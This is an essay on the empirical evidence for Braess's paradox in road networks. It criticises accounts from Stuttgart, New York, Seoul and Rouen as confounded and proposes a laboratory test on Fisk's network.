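New roads opened in Stuttgart's city centre in the late 1960s but did not bring the expected benefits. According to the usual account, from the mathematician Walter Knödel, traffic did not improve until the city closed part of a new road. Murchland reported Knödel's observation in a postscript to his 1970 article on Braess's paradox, and later papers have repeated it. The account lacks the travel times and traffic counts needed to separate the effect of the closure from a change in demand.

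New York closed 42nd Street for Earth Day in 1990, and the expected traffic jam did not occur. The usual source is Gina Kolata's *New York Times* article from that December, *What if They Closed 42d Street and Nobody Noticed?* But that Earth Day was a Sunday, when fewer people commute, and drivers who knew about the closure could avoid the area. One unusual day is also weak evidence about an equilibrium, which players in the laboratory needed dozens of rounds to approach.

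Another explanation involves no change of route. 42nd Street crosses Manhattan's main avenues, so closing it removes cross traffic that drivers on the avenues have to wait for. The same may apply to New York's closure of parts of Broadway in 2009, which reportedly improved traffic flow, because Broadway runs diagonally across the street grid and complicates the junctions it passes through. In the standard model, traffic on one road never delays traffic on another, so a benefit of this kind is not Braess's paradox.

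Seoul's case is more substantial because the change was permanent. The city began to demolish the Cheonggye Expressway in 2003 to restore the stream beneath it, and traffic around the city reportedly sped up. But in 2004, during the work, Seoul also reorganized its bus network, added bus lanes and made transfers cheaper. Some drivers may have switched to public transport as a result. Comparing traffic speeds before and after the project therefore cannot separate the effect of the demolition from that of the bus changes.

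Better data come from a later change in Seoul, the bus lanes that opened in the Jongno district in January 2018. *Interpretations of Downs–Thomson Paradox with Median Bus Lane Operations* uses observed speeds and volumes of cars and buses to study these lanes, and concludes that reducing the road capacity for cars can increase total social benefits. This is compatible with the Downs–Thomson paradox, in which drivers gain as well, but does not establish it, because the total can also rise if bus passengers gain more than drivers lose.

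### When traffic disappears

Many reports of successful road closures mention that some of the traffic disappeared. For example, after a fire closed a bridge in Rouen in 2012, the other bridges carried more traffic, but the total number of cars crossing the city's bridges fell over the next two years. Olivier Razemon called this traffic "evaporation" in *Le Monde* in 2016.

Traffic that disappears after a road closes is evidence against Braess's paradox, though it is sometimes taken as a sign of it. If a link raises the cost of travel and so reduces demand, as in Levinson's example, closing it should lower the cost and attract more travellers. People who stop driving after a closure most likely do so because driving has become slower or less convenient. Those who still drive may find the roads no more crowded than before, but the closure has harmed the people who gave up their trips.

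The transport consultancy Veitch Lister similarly argues that ordinary economics explains both generated and disappearing traffic more easily than Braess's paradox does, because people travel more when travel becomes cheaper and look for alternatives when it becomes more expensive. This does not rule out the paradox in any particular city. But researchers cannot detect it from vehicle counts alone, and if they measure only speeds, they may mistake a fall in demand for a better choice of routes.

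Later papers that cite these cases can easily lose the distinction between measured and computed effects. *Inequality in Congestion Games with Learning Agents* (2026) lists New York, Boston and Seoul as cities where the paradox "has been observed empirically", but the well-known Boston result is a calculation, and the New York and Seoul cases have the weaknesses described above. *Braess's paradox in tandem-running ants* (2026) states that the paradox is frequently observed in humans, which is true in laboratory experiments but much less certain for drivers on roads.

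### Has growth in one population ever lowered another's measured cost?

There appears to be no field measurement of a cost that fell because another population grew, apart from services such as trains, which can improve with use. The evidence for this effect consists of proofs, worked examples and calculations on modelled networks such as Winnipeg's.

The effect would be hard to find even if it were common. A researcher would have to know each driver's origin and destination, because traffic counts on individual roads do not separate the populations. One population would have to grow while the others stayed about the same size, as might happen when a large employer opens. The researcher would also need to show that some through traffic had moved to another route and that this had shortened the journeys of people who shared a road with it. In Fisk's example, three extra travellers from a to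 b shorten the b-to-c journey by only 1%, which ordinary daily variation could easily hide.

A laboratory test would be much simpler. Suppose that ten players travel from a to c on Fisk's network and six travel from b to c. Roads ab and bc each have a cost equal to their load, and the direct road from a to c has a cost equal to its load plus 8. At equilibrium, four of the a-to-c players go through b, and the b-to-c players each have a cost of 10. If 12 players who can travel only from a to b join, all ten a-to-c players take the direct road, and the b-to-c cost falls to 6. The experiment would need only 28 people. The load on road bc would fall by four, which should be visible in averages over many rounds even if individuals switch roads as much as they did in the experiments by Selten and colleagues.
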